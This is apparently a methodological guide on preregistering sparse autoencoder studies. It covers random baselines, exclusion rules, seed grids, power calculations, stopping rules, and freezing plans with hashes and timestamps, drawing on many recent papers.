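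Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three kinds of partly random baseline. The first has a decoder fixed at random directions. The second has an encoder with fixed random weights, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder. The third, which they call soft-frozen, lets each decoder column move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, mainly using activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

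| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, one latent | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), but no single baseline achieves both 0.69 and 0.73. Korznikov and colleagues also report each baseline's results from its best-performing random initialisation. This favours the paper's main claim, which is that the baselines do well. Choosing the strongest baseline would be a sensible precaution in a study trying to show that a new SAE beats it. The interpretability result, 0.87 against 0.90, comes from a single run.

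The trained SAEs also did better in the significance tests than the abstract suggests. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each metric, across two kinds of SAE, three model layers and five baselines, with three seeds each. In one-sided tests, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for causal editing. The trained SAEs won 2 of 6 comparisons in probing and none of 6 in causal editing against soft-frozen decoders, but 19 of 24 and 20 of 24 against the fully random components.

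With only three seeds, the non-significant differences are also imprecise. For example, the difference in probing between the fully trained SAE and the random decoder in the table is 0.029, with a 95% interval of about −0.02 to 0.08. The trained SAE could still have a sizeable advantage.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A column of length 1 can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is its random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to r. If training points u at a feature, the column's cosine similarity with that feature is 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The column can therefore learn a great deal about a given feature, although Korznikov and colleagues argue convincingly that it almost certainly can't match that feature closely.

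The strongest result is for probing with a single latent, where a decoder of random directions reached an accuracy of 0.692, far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will track any given concept by chance. An accuracy of 0.70 reported without a baseline is therefore weak evidence that training the decoder found anything.

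They present their work as a criticism of current metrics, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines with the same data and settings as the candidate, using several seeds where possible, and looking at the gap on each metric instead of a single pass or fail. A confirmatory plan can follow this advice for its secondary metrics, but it still needs to specify the gap required on the primary one.

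Heap and colleagues used the same recipe to train TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they fed noise into the trained model, drawing a new random vector each time a token appeared. In many settings, the interpretability scores for the random models were close to those for the trained ones, while the control's scores stayed near chance. A high score therefore doesn't show that a latent reflects something the model learned.

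Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies with contrary evidence. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues showed that interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models, and in a study of chess models, SAEs found much more structure in the trained ones. Heap and colleagues' own results partly agree, since random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low and the gap between trained and random models narrowed with size.

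Heap and colleagues also point out that a random network still passes on much of the structure of its input, such as which word is present, and an SAE can find that structure. A latent that fires on a single word is easy to describe, so its high interpretability score may be correct, but the score doesn't show that the model learned the structure. Consistent with this, they found that latents from random models tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens, while latents in later layers of trained models fired on a wider range. This measure of token range separates trained from random models better than the interpretability score does, but it can't replace a baseline, because the noise control also scored high on it.

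A claim that SAEs are useful for a task needs a different baseline: the best simple method that doesn't use an SAE. Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak. A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC above 0.999. Probes using a single SAE latent were clearly worse. Probes using about 20 latents matched the linear probe on familiar data but not on the new jailbreaks. Karvonen and colleagues also report that baselines beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks.

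Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. They used SAE latents to find flaws in the training data, such as questions appearing only in the harmless examples, and fixed those flaws before training either kind of probe, so the linear probe benefited too. They think they could have found the flaws in other ways. Still, a team can avoid the problem by stating in its plan how it will clean the data and which methods will get the cleaned version.

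Whichever baseline suits the claim, the plan should give it the same data, number of seeds and tuning effort as the SAE. A deliberately broken SAE is also worth scoring. One of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same kind. We can therefore learn little from near-equal causal editing scores on that model, because even a useless SAE comes within 0.042 of a trained one.

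### Failed runs

The same collapsed baseline shows why a plan needs to define failure. Korznikov and colleagues included it in their tests, and the trained SAE beat it on all three metrics. Excluding it would reduce the trained SAEs' wins against fully random components to 18 of 23 comparisons for probing and 19 of 23 for causal editing. The change is small, but it would have been better to decide in advance whether to exclude the baseline.

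The definition can't depend on the primary metric. Suppose a team discards the lowest-scoring tenth of its runs as "failed". With normally distributed scores, this raises the expected average by about 0.2 standard deviations even if nothing went wrong in any run. A team is also more likely to look for faults in a run with a disappointing score. An automatic check of the training log, made before anyone scores the SAE, avoids both problems. For example:

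1. A run has failed if its loss becomes infinite or NaN, if it stops before the final step, or if fewer than 1% of its latents fire on a fixed sample of a million training tokens.
2. If the cause was outside the training, such as a power cut or a full disk, the team starts the run again with the same seed and settings.
3. If the training itself failed, the team doesn't replace the run. It uses the SAE's actual score if there is one, and otherwise the score of a useless SAE.
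4. If a baseline fails on every seed, the comparison is undefined.

The third rule treats instability as part of the recipe, so failed runs count toward its average. Suppose recipe A fails on two of ten seeds and averages 0.90 on the other eight, while recipe B never fails and averages 0.88. If the failures are excluded, A wins by 0.02. But if each failed SAE scores 0.50, including them lowers A's average to 0.82, and B wins by 0.06. A team interested only in successful runs could replace failed ones using a list of reserve seeds, in a fixed order and up to a fixed number. It would then have to limit its claim to successful runs and report how many failed.

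### Dead and very frequent latents

Suppose two SAEs have the same number of latents. In the first, 40% of the latents are dead and 70% of the live ones are interpretable. In the second, 10% are dead and 60% of the live ones are interpretable. The second SAE has a lower interpretable share than the first if the denominator is live latents (60% against 70%), but a higher share if the denominator is all latents (54% against 42%).

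The right denominator depends on the claim. Someone who will browse the live latents needs to know what share of them are interpretable. A comparison of two recipes at the same width and training compute should also include dead latents in the denominator. The plan can report both shares, but it has to state which one will be used to judge the claim.

The preregistration also has to define which latents count as live. Korznikov and colleagues exclude latents that fire on fewer than one token in a million. This rule removed only 0.1% of latents from their trained SAEs and at most 1% from the baselines, so it could hardly have affected their comparison.

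The exclusions are much larger in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026), which adds a penalty on large weights when training TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M-deduped. The paper counts a latent as alive if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1. By this rule, all 16,384 latents were alive without the penalty and 1,699 with it. The exact threshold mattered little because most similarities were either well above it or close to zero. The rule uses no text, so the result can't depend on the choice of corpus, but a latent counted as alive may never fire.

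Jedryszek and Crook then sampled 300 live latents from each SAE and had a language model describe them. All 300 descriptions were valid without the penalty, but only 185 were valid with it. To steer the model, they added the direction of each latent with a valid description to the activations on three prompts. A judge model then scored whether the output moved towards the described concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% without the penalty to 13.0% with it. They state that this result applies only to latents with valid descriptions. The table shows the success rates under other rules, which count latents without a valid description, and dead latents, as failures.

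| Denominator | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled live latents with a valid description | 57 of 900 attempts (6.3%) | 72 of 555 attempts (13.0%) |
| All sampled live latents | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 900 (8.0%) |
| All 16,384 latents | 6.3% | about 0.8% |

The difference in the second row is not statistically significant (p is about 0.17), and the third row reverses the result. All three rows are correct. The first is useful to someone who will steer only with latents they can describe, and the third to someone who wants as many steerable latents as possible from an SAE of this width. If Jedryszek and Crook had chosen among these rules after seeing the table, they could have reported a doubling, no clear difference or a large loss.

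Very frequent latents also need a rule. Smith and colleagues say that latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens are often uninterpretable, and they changed the training penalty to suppress them. Excluding these latents at evaluation is a much weaker remedy. In the frequency-weighting example, dropping the 100 frequent latents would raise the weighted score from 0.51 to 0.90, even though they would still make up most of the SAE's active latents. It is safer to keep them in the primary metric and report the score without them as a secondary result.

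### Special tokens

Special tokens include the start-of-sequence token, padding and the markers that divide a chat into turns. They can greatly affect an average. In the explained-variance example, leaving out the first token while keeping the same average activation would lower the score from 0.98 to 0.70. A team that tried it both ways could report either number and describe the choice as routine data cleaning.

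Excluding every special token can discard useful measurements. Smith and colleagues found that the marker closing the user's turn was one of the best places to detect a harmful request, nearly as good as searching the whole prompt. They think the model gathers information about the request there. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* uses a different rule because it compares prompts before and after a change in wording or format. It takes measurements at the last non-special token of a phrase shared by both versions, so text added before the phrase can't move the measurement to a different word.

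The plan should list the excluded tokens by their tokenizer IDs and specify which steps the rule covers: SAE training, latent selection, the primary metric, L0 and the count of dead latents. A token excluded from the score stays in the model's input, so it can still affect the activations of later tokens.

### Unusable test items

Some test items can't be scored. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, each case combines a prompt, an SAE and a type of change to the prompt, and the score is the average response of the latents that react consistently. In an analysis of 90,000 cases, 18 had no such latents, and the paper counts these as unavailable rather than as zero.

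Counting the missing cases as zero would also have been defensible, since a case with no consistent response arguably has a response of zero. The choice could have affected the main claim, that added context and new formatting cause larger responses than small edits. All 18 missing cases involved small edits, so counting them as zero would have lowered the average for small edits and made the claimed difference larger. Omitting them therefore works slightly against the claim. In the paper's main analysis, where 4 of 162,000 cases were unavailable, the difference was 0.8740 with those cases omitted and 0.8741 with them counted as zero.

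It is good practice to report the average both with missing items left out and with them filled in. For a score between 0 and 1, a team can work out the largest possible difference in advance: if a share q of the items is missing, filling them in can't move the average by more than q. The maximum change is 0.0002 if 18 in 90,000 items are missing, but 0.1 if one in ten is missing, which is enough to change most verdicts. The plan can set a limit on missing items, above which the verdict is "undefined".

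Another exclusion in the same paper is much larger. To study when prompt changes cause a safety classifier to make mistakes, the paper kept only cases where the classifier was right before the change and all the measurements were available. This dropped 15% of the 1,800 cases for Gemma, leaving 1,524, and 20% for Llama, leaving 1,445. The rule is reasonable because a classifier that is already wrong can't newly fail. However, the results apply only to prompts that the classifier first got right, and these may differ between the two models. A direct comparison of the models would need to use only the cases that both classifiers got right, or count every case.

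In studies that use a judge model, the scoring program can't parse some of the replies. The plan should state how many times the program will retry and what score an item gets if every attempt fails. Dropping such items is risky if one recipe produces more of them, as happened with the descriptions in Jedryszek and Crook's study, so the team should report the number of exclusions for each recipe and reason.

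## Fixing the training settings, the seed grid and the stopping step

Published results conflict on which kind of SAE learns the most similar latents when only the seed changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty learned more similar latents across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found TopK and BatchTopK SAEs the most consistent. The two studies used different widths, token budgets and measures of agreement, and any of these could explain the conflict. A team that chose them after seeing its results could have reported either answer.

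### The settings to fix

The table lists what a plan should state about training, with the values Song and colleagues used for SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M.

| Setting | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The activation rule and every term in the loss | Seven designs, including TopK, Gated and JumpReLU |
| Width | The number of latents | 16,384 |
| Sparsity | k, the target L0 or the penalty, and any warm-up | Penalty phased in over 5,000 steps, where there is one |
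| Learning rate | The peak value and the whole schedule | Warm-up over 1,000 steps, decay from 80% of the run |
| Batch size | Activations per step | 2,048 |
| Token budget | The total for each run | 500 million |

Extra loss terms are easy to forget. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues) used one that gives dead latents a training signal. It treats a latent as dead after about 164,000 tokens without firing, far fewer than the 10 million that other teams use when they count dead latents after training. A plan may therefore need separate definitions of "dead" for the loss term and for the final count.

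Changing a setting can also improve one metric and worsen another. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 80 in TopK SAEs on GPT-2, explained variance rose from 0.862 to 0.902, but the share of latents that almost never reappeared under other seeds also rose, from 5.3% to 11.8%. The team therefore has to state in the plan both its k and the reason for choosing it.

### Choosing settings in a pilot

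Few teams know good values for the training settings in advance, so they usually try several in a pilot. The plan should record the values tried, the number of seeds for each, and the metric used to choose among them. The main run then needs new seeds, as it does after any pilot.

Song and colleagues didn't take this last step. For each architecture, they chose the configuration with the highest consistency over three seeds, and their headline figure of about 0.80 for TopK comes from this search. This is reasonable evidence for their main claim, that high consistency is attainable, but weaker evidence that one architecture beats another, because the scores also depend on how thoroughly they searched each architecture's configurations.

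New seeds remove any luck in the pilot scores but don't correct for unequal tuning. Suppose two designs are equally good overall, and the true average scores of different settings within each design have a standard deviation of 0.010. A team tries 20 settings for its new design and 5 for the baseline. Even if the pilot correctly identifies the best setting for each, the new design will lead by about (1.87 − 1.16) × 0.010, or 0.007. The lead will remain however many new seeds the team runs, because the chosen setting really is better, but the baseline would probably have done as well with 20 tries.

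Equal effort means that each method gets the same number of hyperparameter configurations, seeds per configuration and tokens per run, and the same selection metric. If the new method has an extra hyperparameter to tune, those trials should count toward the same total. A team that can't tune the baseline can compare its published defaults with the new method's defaults, and limit the claim to default settings.

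Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, note that earlier studies of consistency differed in width, sparsity and training procedure, which makes their results hard to compare. They ran seven methods, including their own, under one protocol on two vision and two language models, at three widths and three sparsity levels. That is a clear improvement, but a shared protocol doesn't guarantee equal tuning. Their own method has settings that the baselines lack, such as the strength of a penalty on similar latents. They report that their method improves decoder-column consistency by 17.6% over the average of six baselines. In a confirmatory plan, it is better to name one comparator, usually the baseline that did best in the pilot, because weak baselines lower the average.

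A comparison at one width supports a claim about that width only, because the ranking can depend on width. In their tests on artificial data with 3,072 true features, ReLU and TopK SAEs recovered the true directions equally well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. With 9,216 features and SAEs of the same width, ReLU scored 0.78 and TopK 0.23.

The metric used to choose k in a pilot can also favor a poor value. Song and colleagues suggest choosing the k at which latents are most consistent across seeds. In their artificial data, which had 8 active features per input, recovery of the true features peaked at k = 8, and setting k too low did more harm than setting it too high. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, a rule based on the share of recurring latents would have picked the smallest k tried, which had the worst reconstruction. Fixing a minimum explained variance before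 the pilot would prevent this.

### One stopping step

The simplest rule is to stop at the same fixed step for every recipe and seed. The plan also has to state the intended length of the run, because the learning-rate schedule depends on it. Song and colleagues' runs lasted about 244,000 steps, and the learning rate began to fall at about step 195,000. An SAE saved at step 190,000 had therefore trained at the full rate throughout, whereas in a run planned to end at that step, the rate would already have fallen.

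The stopping step can change which method scores higher. In Song and colleagues' runs, BatchTopK started with lower consistency than Gated SAEs, overtook them later, and was still improving when training ended. Stopping early would have reversed the order, and training for longer might have widened the gap. The team can use a pilot to test whether the training budget is long enough, by continuing a few runs to twice the planned length and checking whether the primary metric changes. If it does and the team can't train for longer, the claim should include the budget, as in "after 500 million tokens".

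A stopping rule can adapt to each run if it uses only validation data. For example:

1. Every 25 million tokens, compute the reconstruction error on a fixed validation set that shares no documents with the test set.
2. Stop when the lowest error so far has fallen by less than 0.5% over the last 100 million tokens, or at one billion tokens.
3. Score the SAE from the step at which training stopped, even if an earlier SAE checkpoint does better on the benchmark.

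The stopping rule works best with a constant learning rate, since lowering the rate on a schedule often causes a late drop in error that the rule would miss. Different recipes may also stop after different numbers of tokens. The study then compares recipes that include the stopping rule, and the team should report how many tokens each run used.

### What changes with the seed

Reconstruction can be almost identical across seeds while the latents differ. To compare latents, researchers need to match them, since the numbering is arbitrary. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of their directions,

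cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖)

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Paulo and Belrose paired every latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

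By this rule, two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents, and two with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42%. The Pythia SAEs saw the same data in the same order, so the seeds changed only their initial weights. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had good automated descriptions, so a latent can be easy to interpret but absent from every other run. Overlap fell as width and k increased, and rose with longer training.

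Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears in the others. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if any decoder column there had a similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

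Stable latents carried most of the useful signal. Gerasimov and colleagues removed either a number of stable latents or four times as many unstable ones, and removing the stable ones did much more damage to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The factor of four was meant to offset the lower firing rate of unstable latents (0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones). It overcorrected, removing about 1.6 times as much activity from the unstable group, which if anything strengthens their conclusion.

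With more training, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens. Individually these latents rarely reappear, but together they span much the same subspace in each SAE, so they are not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane, and found that each SAE recovered the plane but divided it up differently. They don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

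Song and colleagues use an average in place of a threshold. Their consistency score for two SAEs with n latents each is

(1/n) max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

where the maximum is over all one-to-one pairings and the sum is over the pairs. A score of 0.80 can have quite different causes. Every pair could have a similarity of 0.80, or three-quarters of them could have 1.0 and the rest 0.2. With a threshold of 0.7, the first case would count as 100% shared and the second as 75%.

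The absolute value is a more serious problem for ReLU and TopK SAEs. Their latents can only add positive multiples of their columns, so two latents with opposite columns push the activation in opposite directions. Taking the absolute value scores them as a perfect match. Jedryszek and Crook also use absolute similarities. A plan for these SAEs should keep the sign unless there is a reason to drop it.

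Rare latents also lower the consistency score. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, matched pairs that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the group that fired most often. Excluding rare latents can therefore raise the score without any change in training.

Matching directions doesn't guarantee that latents behave alike. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two SAEs can have the same decoder and equally good reconstruction but activate different latents on the same input. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested the practical consequence in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. Li removed a latent from one SAE, separately removed its match from an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the effects on the model's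 output. If the changes are δ and δ′, the error is

Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over the test images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, meaning that the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the original effect.

Li tested three combinations of model, layer and width, with five SAEs and 2,560 matched pairs in each. The pass rates were 12%, 41% and 70%. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions. Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7. But in the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with both similarities above 0.7 failed. The SAEs in that setting reconstructed almost equally well, leaving 10.4% to 10.5% of the variance unexplained.

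The study is also a useful example of fixing choices in advance. Li designed the test in a separate development setting, fixed the pass mark, two controls and three comparisons before measuring the main settings, and marked later additions as post hoc. In the first comparison, the matched pairs beat the controls by the required margin in all three settings. The second tested whether the test agreed with itself more than with a prediction from cosine similarity, and it met its margin in one setting, by a single pair. The third was meant to test whether latents that pass also keep their names, but too few latents could be named to tell.

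| Study | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both similarities at least 0.7 | 30% of latents |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | The same | 42% of latents |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | Any decoder column with a similarity of at least 0.7 | 75% of latents in an average pair of SAEs |
| Song and colleagues, Pythia-160M | Average absolute decoder similarity after pairing | About 0.80 |
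| Li, vision models | Removing either latent has nearly the same effect | 12% to 70% of matched pairs |

The models and widths in the table differ as well as the rules, so it can't show how much each matters. The choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching probably matters little, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two gave almost the same set of matched latents. A plan should still state the matching method, the directions compared, the treatment of signs, the threshold and which latents are included.

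### How many seeds to run

Suppose a team trains recipes A and B with the same n seeds and computes the difference in score for each seed. If the differences have standard deviation s_d, their average has a standard error of s_d/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires the average to be at least z_a = 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of reaching that, the true difference d has to be another z_b = 0.84 standard errors away. Setting d = (z_a + z_b)s_d/√n and solving for n gives

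n = ((z_a + z_b)s_d / d)²

The formula treats s_d as known, but the team estimates it from the same few seeds and so has to use the t-distribution. A standard correction adds z_a²/2, or about two seeds.

| d / s_d | Seeds from the formula | Seeds with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 34 |

The correction is approximate, so with fewer than about six seeds it is better to calculate the power exactly or by simulation. Song et al. and Korznikov et al. used three seeds per condition. With three seeds, a paired test has 80% power only if the true difference is more than three times s_d.

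If the verdict depends on a materiality threshold, as in Richards's study, d is the expected difference minus that threshold. With a threshold of 0.020 and an s_d of 0.010, an expected difference of 0.030 gives d = 0.010 and requires 10 seeds, while an expected difference of 0.025 gives d = 0.005 and requires 34.

The pilot's estimate of s_d is usually the weakest part of the calculation, because the required number of seeds grows with its square. A cautious team can instead use the upper limit of a one-sided 80% confidence interval for s_d, which for five pairs is 1.56 times the estimate. In the example with d = 0.010, this raises the number of seeds from 10 to 21.

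Pairing helps only if the two recipes' scores tend to rise and fall together. If both have standard deviation s and their scores have correlation ρ, then

s_d = s√(2(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.5, the formula gives half as many seeds as with ρ = 0. Two recipes of the same width can start from the same weights and use the data in the same order, which may produce some correlation. If the widths differ, the same seed number gives different initial weights, and the recipes can share only the data order and the test items. The team should estimate ρ in the pilot instead of assuming that a shared seed number produces correlation. They also have to state in the plan what the seed controls. Gerasimov and colleagues kept the data order fixed, so their results don't show how much a new order would change the latents.

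### Why more tokens do not replace more seeds

An SAE produces an activation for every token, so a team with one SAE per recipe can have millions of measurements. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation s, and between independent test tokens with standard deviation t, the average over n seeds with m tokens each has variance

s²/n + t²/(nm)

Testing on more tokens shrinks only the second term. Suppose s is 0.010 and t is 0.5. One SAE tested on a million tokens has a standard error of 0.0100, almost all of it from the seed. Ten SAEs tested on 1,000 tokens each have a standard error of 0.0059, with a hundredth of the test data in total.

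Treating tokens as seeds produces false positives. If two recipes are equally good and a team compares one SAE from each on a million tokens, a test based on tokens alone will be significant about 92% of the time. The test correctly detects that the two SAEs differ, but that difference is almost no evidence about the recipes.

The same applies to latents. Li's 2,560 pairs in each setting come from five SAEs, and Li computes the intervals by resampling latents while keeping the SAEs fixed. In the setting with the 12% pass rate, the interval is 9.6% to 14.2%. Li states that this interval covers only variation between sampled latents, so the pass rate from another five SAEs could fall outside it more often than readers would expect from a 95% interval.

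### Combining the seeds and reporting every cell

A cell is one combination of settings, such as one recipe at one width and sparsity, and the seed grid lists every seed to be run in every cell. For a comparison of two recipes, the plan could state this rule:

1. Average any repeated evaluations of the same SAE, so that each SAE has one score.
2. Subtract the baseline's score from the new recipe's score for each seed.
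3. Average the differences, giving each seed equal weight, and compute a 95% interval from the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

Consistency scores need a different interval because they compare SAEs in pairs. Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs make 36 pairs, but each SAE appears in eight of them, so an unusual SAE affects eight scores. The team can recompute the average with each SAE left out in turn and base the interval on how much the average changes.

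If the grid has several cells per recipe, the team should state in the plan whether it will judge the claim on one named cell or on an average over cells. Reporting only the best cell would bring back the selection bias that the seed grid was meant to remove. The team should publish the score of every run in every cell, including failed runs and uninteresting cells.

The number of seeds also has to stay fixed. If a team tests after five seeds, then adds five more and tests again only when the first result isn't significant, its chance of a false positive rises from 5% to roughly 8%. In case computing time runs out, the team can train one seed in every cell before starting the next seed, so that a shortage means fewer seeds everywhere rather than missing cells.

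### Plascencia's study: no recoveries in 200 runs

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, by Alexis Plascencia, reports part of a seed grid. It follows an open problem that specified the data, training and outcomes in advance. The data contain 256 true features, each a random direction in 64 dimensions. Some features come in nested pairs, where a "child" is active only when its "parent" is. The full grid crosses 11 levels of nesting with 5 sparsity penalties and 3 SAE widths, making 165 cells with 20 seeds each.

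Plascencia asked when an SAE recovers the features and when it merges nested ones. Full recovery requires every feature to have its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Across 10 cells (200 runs), Plascencia found no full recovery and no merged pair. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but only 0.42% of the features had their own latent that met the threshold. Continuing one cell's 20 runs to twice the planned number of updates raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729.

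Zero recoveries doesn't mean that the chance of recovery is zero. If each run recovers the features with probability p, the chance of no recoveries in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This bound is 13.9% for the 20 runs in one cell and 1.5% for all 200. The pooled bound also holds for the average of the ten cells' probabilities when they differ, because for a given average, the chance of no recoveries is highest when the probabilities are all equal. It doesn't rule out a much higher probability in one cell. Plascencia presents the pooled bound only as a description because it may seem to require the same p in every cell.

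Twenty seeds are too few to rule out a recovery rate of 5% or more in one cell, which would take 59 runs without a recovery. Estimates of rates above zero are also imprecise with 20 seeds. In the one cell with 512 latents, two or more latents represented the same true feature in 5 of 20 runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 49%.

The 20 runs in each cell differ only in their initial weights. All ten cells use the same 256 directions, and all runs at a given level of nesting share one dataset. The bounds therefore apply to new initial weights for those features and data, but not to other sets of features, because the study samples only one set.

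It is unclear whether Plascencia preregistered the choice of the ten cells. The paper calls the outcome definitions and the implementation preregistered and lists a preregistration document in its code repository. It says only that the cells were chosen to answer the two questions judged most informative: how the outcome depends on the penalty and how it depends on nesting. Nine of the ten cells lie on the two lines through the grid that address these questions, which suggests they were chosen by design rather than for their results. Computing time is another likely reason for measuring so few. A cell took 10.2 hours with 256 latents and 17.5 hours with 512, so completing those two widths alone would take about 1,500 hours.

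A version of the experiment that takes less compute makes selection less of a concern. Plascencia trained all 165 cells with 20 seeds each, using small random batches instead of the whole dataset at each update, and again found no recoveries or merged pairs. Only 2,200 of these 3,300 runs count as tests of recovery, since an SAE with 128 latents can't give each of 256 features its own latent. The upper bound on the average recovery rate across those 2,200 runs is 0.14%. This is strong evidence about small-batch training, but Plascencia acknowledges that it doesn't settle the original problem, which specified using the whole dataset at each update.

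The paper reports results for all ten cells, as it should, but is inconsistent about the saved weights. It says in one paragraph that the initial and final SAE checkpoints for all 200 runs are available, but in the next it lists final checkpoints for only six cells, or 120 runs.

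## Freezing the plan, proving its date and reporting changes

A team that can edit its plan unnoticed isn't bound by it. Freezing a dated version lets readers compare any later change with the original. Readers need to know exactly which text and code the team froze, and they need better evidence of the date than the team's word.

### The freeze, step by step

1. Finish the text. Fill in every blank, number the clauses so that later changes can refer to them, and list the pilots and what they found.
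2. Run the whole analysis on dummy data with the same size and format as the real data. Use one version with no effect and one with a planted effect, and check that the code gives the right verdict for each.
3. Make a manifest, which lists every frozen file with its hash. Include the plan, the code, the configuration, the seed grid and the list of documents in each split.
4. Get an outside timestamp for the manifest.
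5. Deposit the plan, manifest and timestamp in a registry, either publicly or under an embargo that hides them until a set date.
6. Start the main run, using a script that stops if any file no longer matches its hash.

The usual hash is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. Because the manifest contains the hash of every other file, a timestamp for the manifest covers them all.

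Hashed files have to stay identical to the last byte. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of coding assistants in long sessions, published hashes for 15 planning documents. The team then hid the author line in six of them for anonymous review, so those six copies fail the hash check, although the originals pass. *LuthorSQL* (2026), a study of a model that writes database queries, hashed each plan and added run records below the registered text. In one plan the team filled in a blank inside that text, so the hash now matches only an earlier version of the file. Keeping names and run records in separate files avoids both problems.

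The deposit also has to be easy to identify. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked preregistered psychology papers against their plans, and required each plan to be permanent, read-only, time-stamped, public, easy to identify and held by a third party. They left out four of 38 plans because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan, or couldn't find it in the registry. One link, for example, led to an editable project containing files for several studies.

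### What each kind of record proves

| Record | What it shows | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 hash | The released file is the one the team hashed | When the team hashed it |
| Git commit | The order of changes, if nobody has rewritten the history | The true date |
| Trusted timestamp | The hashed file existed by a certain time | Whether the team also timestamped other plans |
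| Public registry | The plan existed by a certain time, and others can find it even if the study fails | Whether the team had already seen the data |

In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) studies how much less training data a neural network needs when its design respects a symmetry of the task. Adly wrote the protocol in a design document, and the program checks the configuration's hash every time it starts. Adly explains that this check shows that the released configuration matches the data, but not that the configuration came first. The study had no external registration.

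Adly also changed the main estimate after seeing the data. The original analysis predicted that the data requirement would fall as the symmetry increased, but it rose for every model because the task also became harder. Adly therefore compared the symmetric network with an ordinary one. The new estimate was 1.28, close to the theoretical value of 1, but a more cautious interval from a replication ran from −0.63 to 1.72. Adly rightly calls the study exploratory. An outside timestamp would have shown when the design document was written, but the new estimate would still have been exploratory because it was chosen after seeing the data.

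The date on a git commit normally comes from the user's computer, and the user can set it to anything. Altering an old commit changes the hashes of all later ones, but this exposes tampering only if someone else has a copy of the original history. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) calls its git timestamp an "immutable mark" and says nobody could revise a prediction afterwards without leaving evidence. This claim is too strong if only the researchers have the commit.

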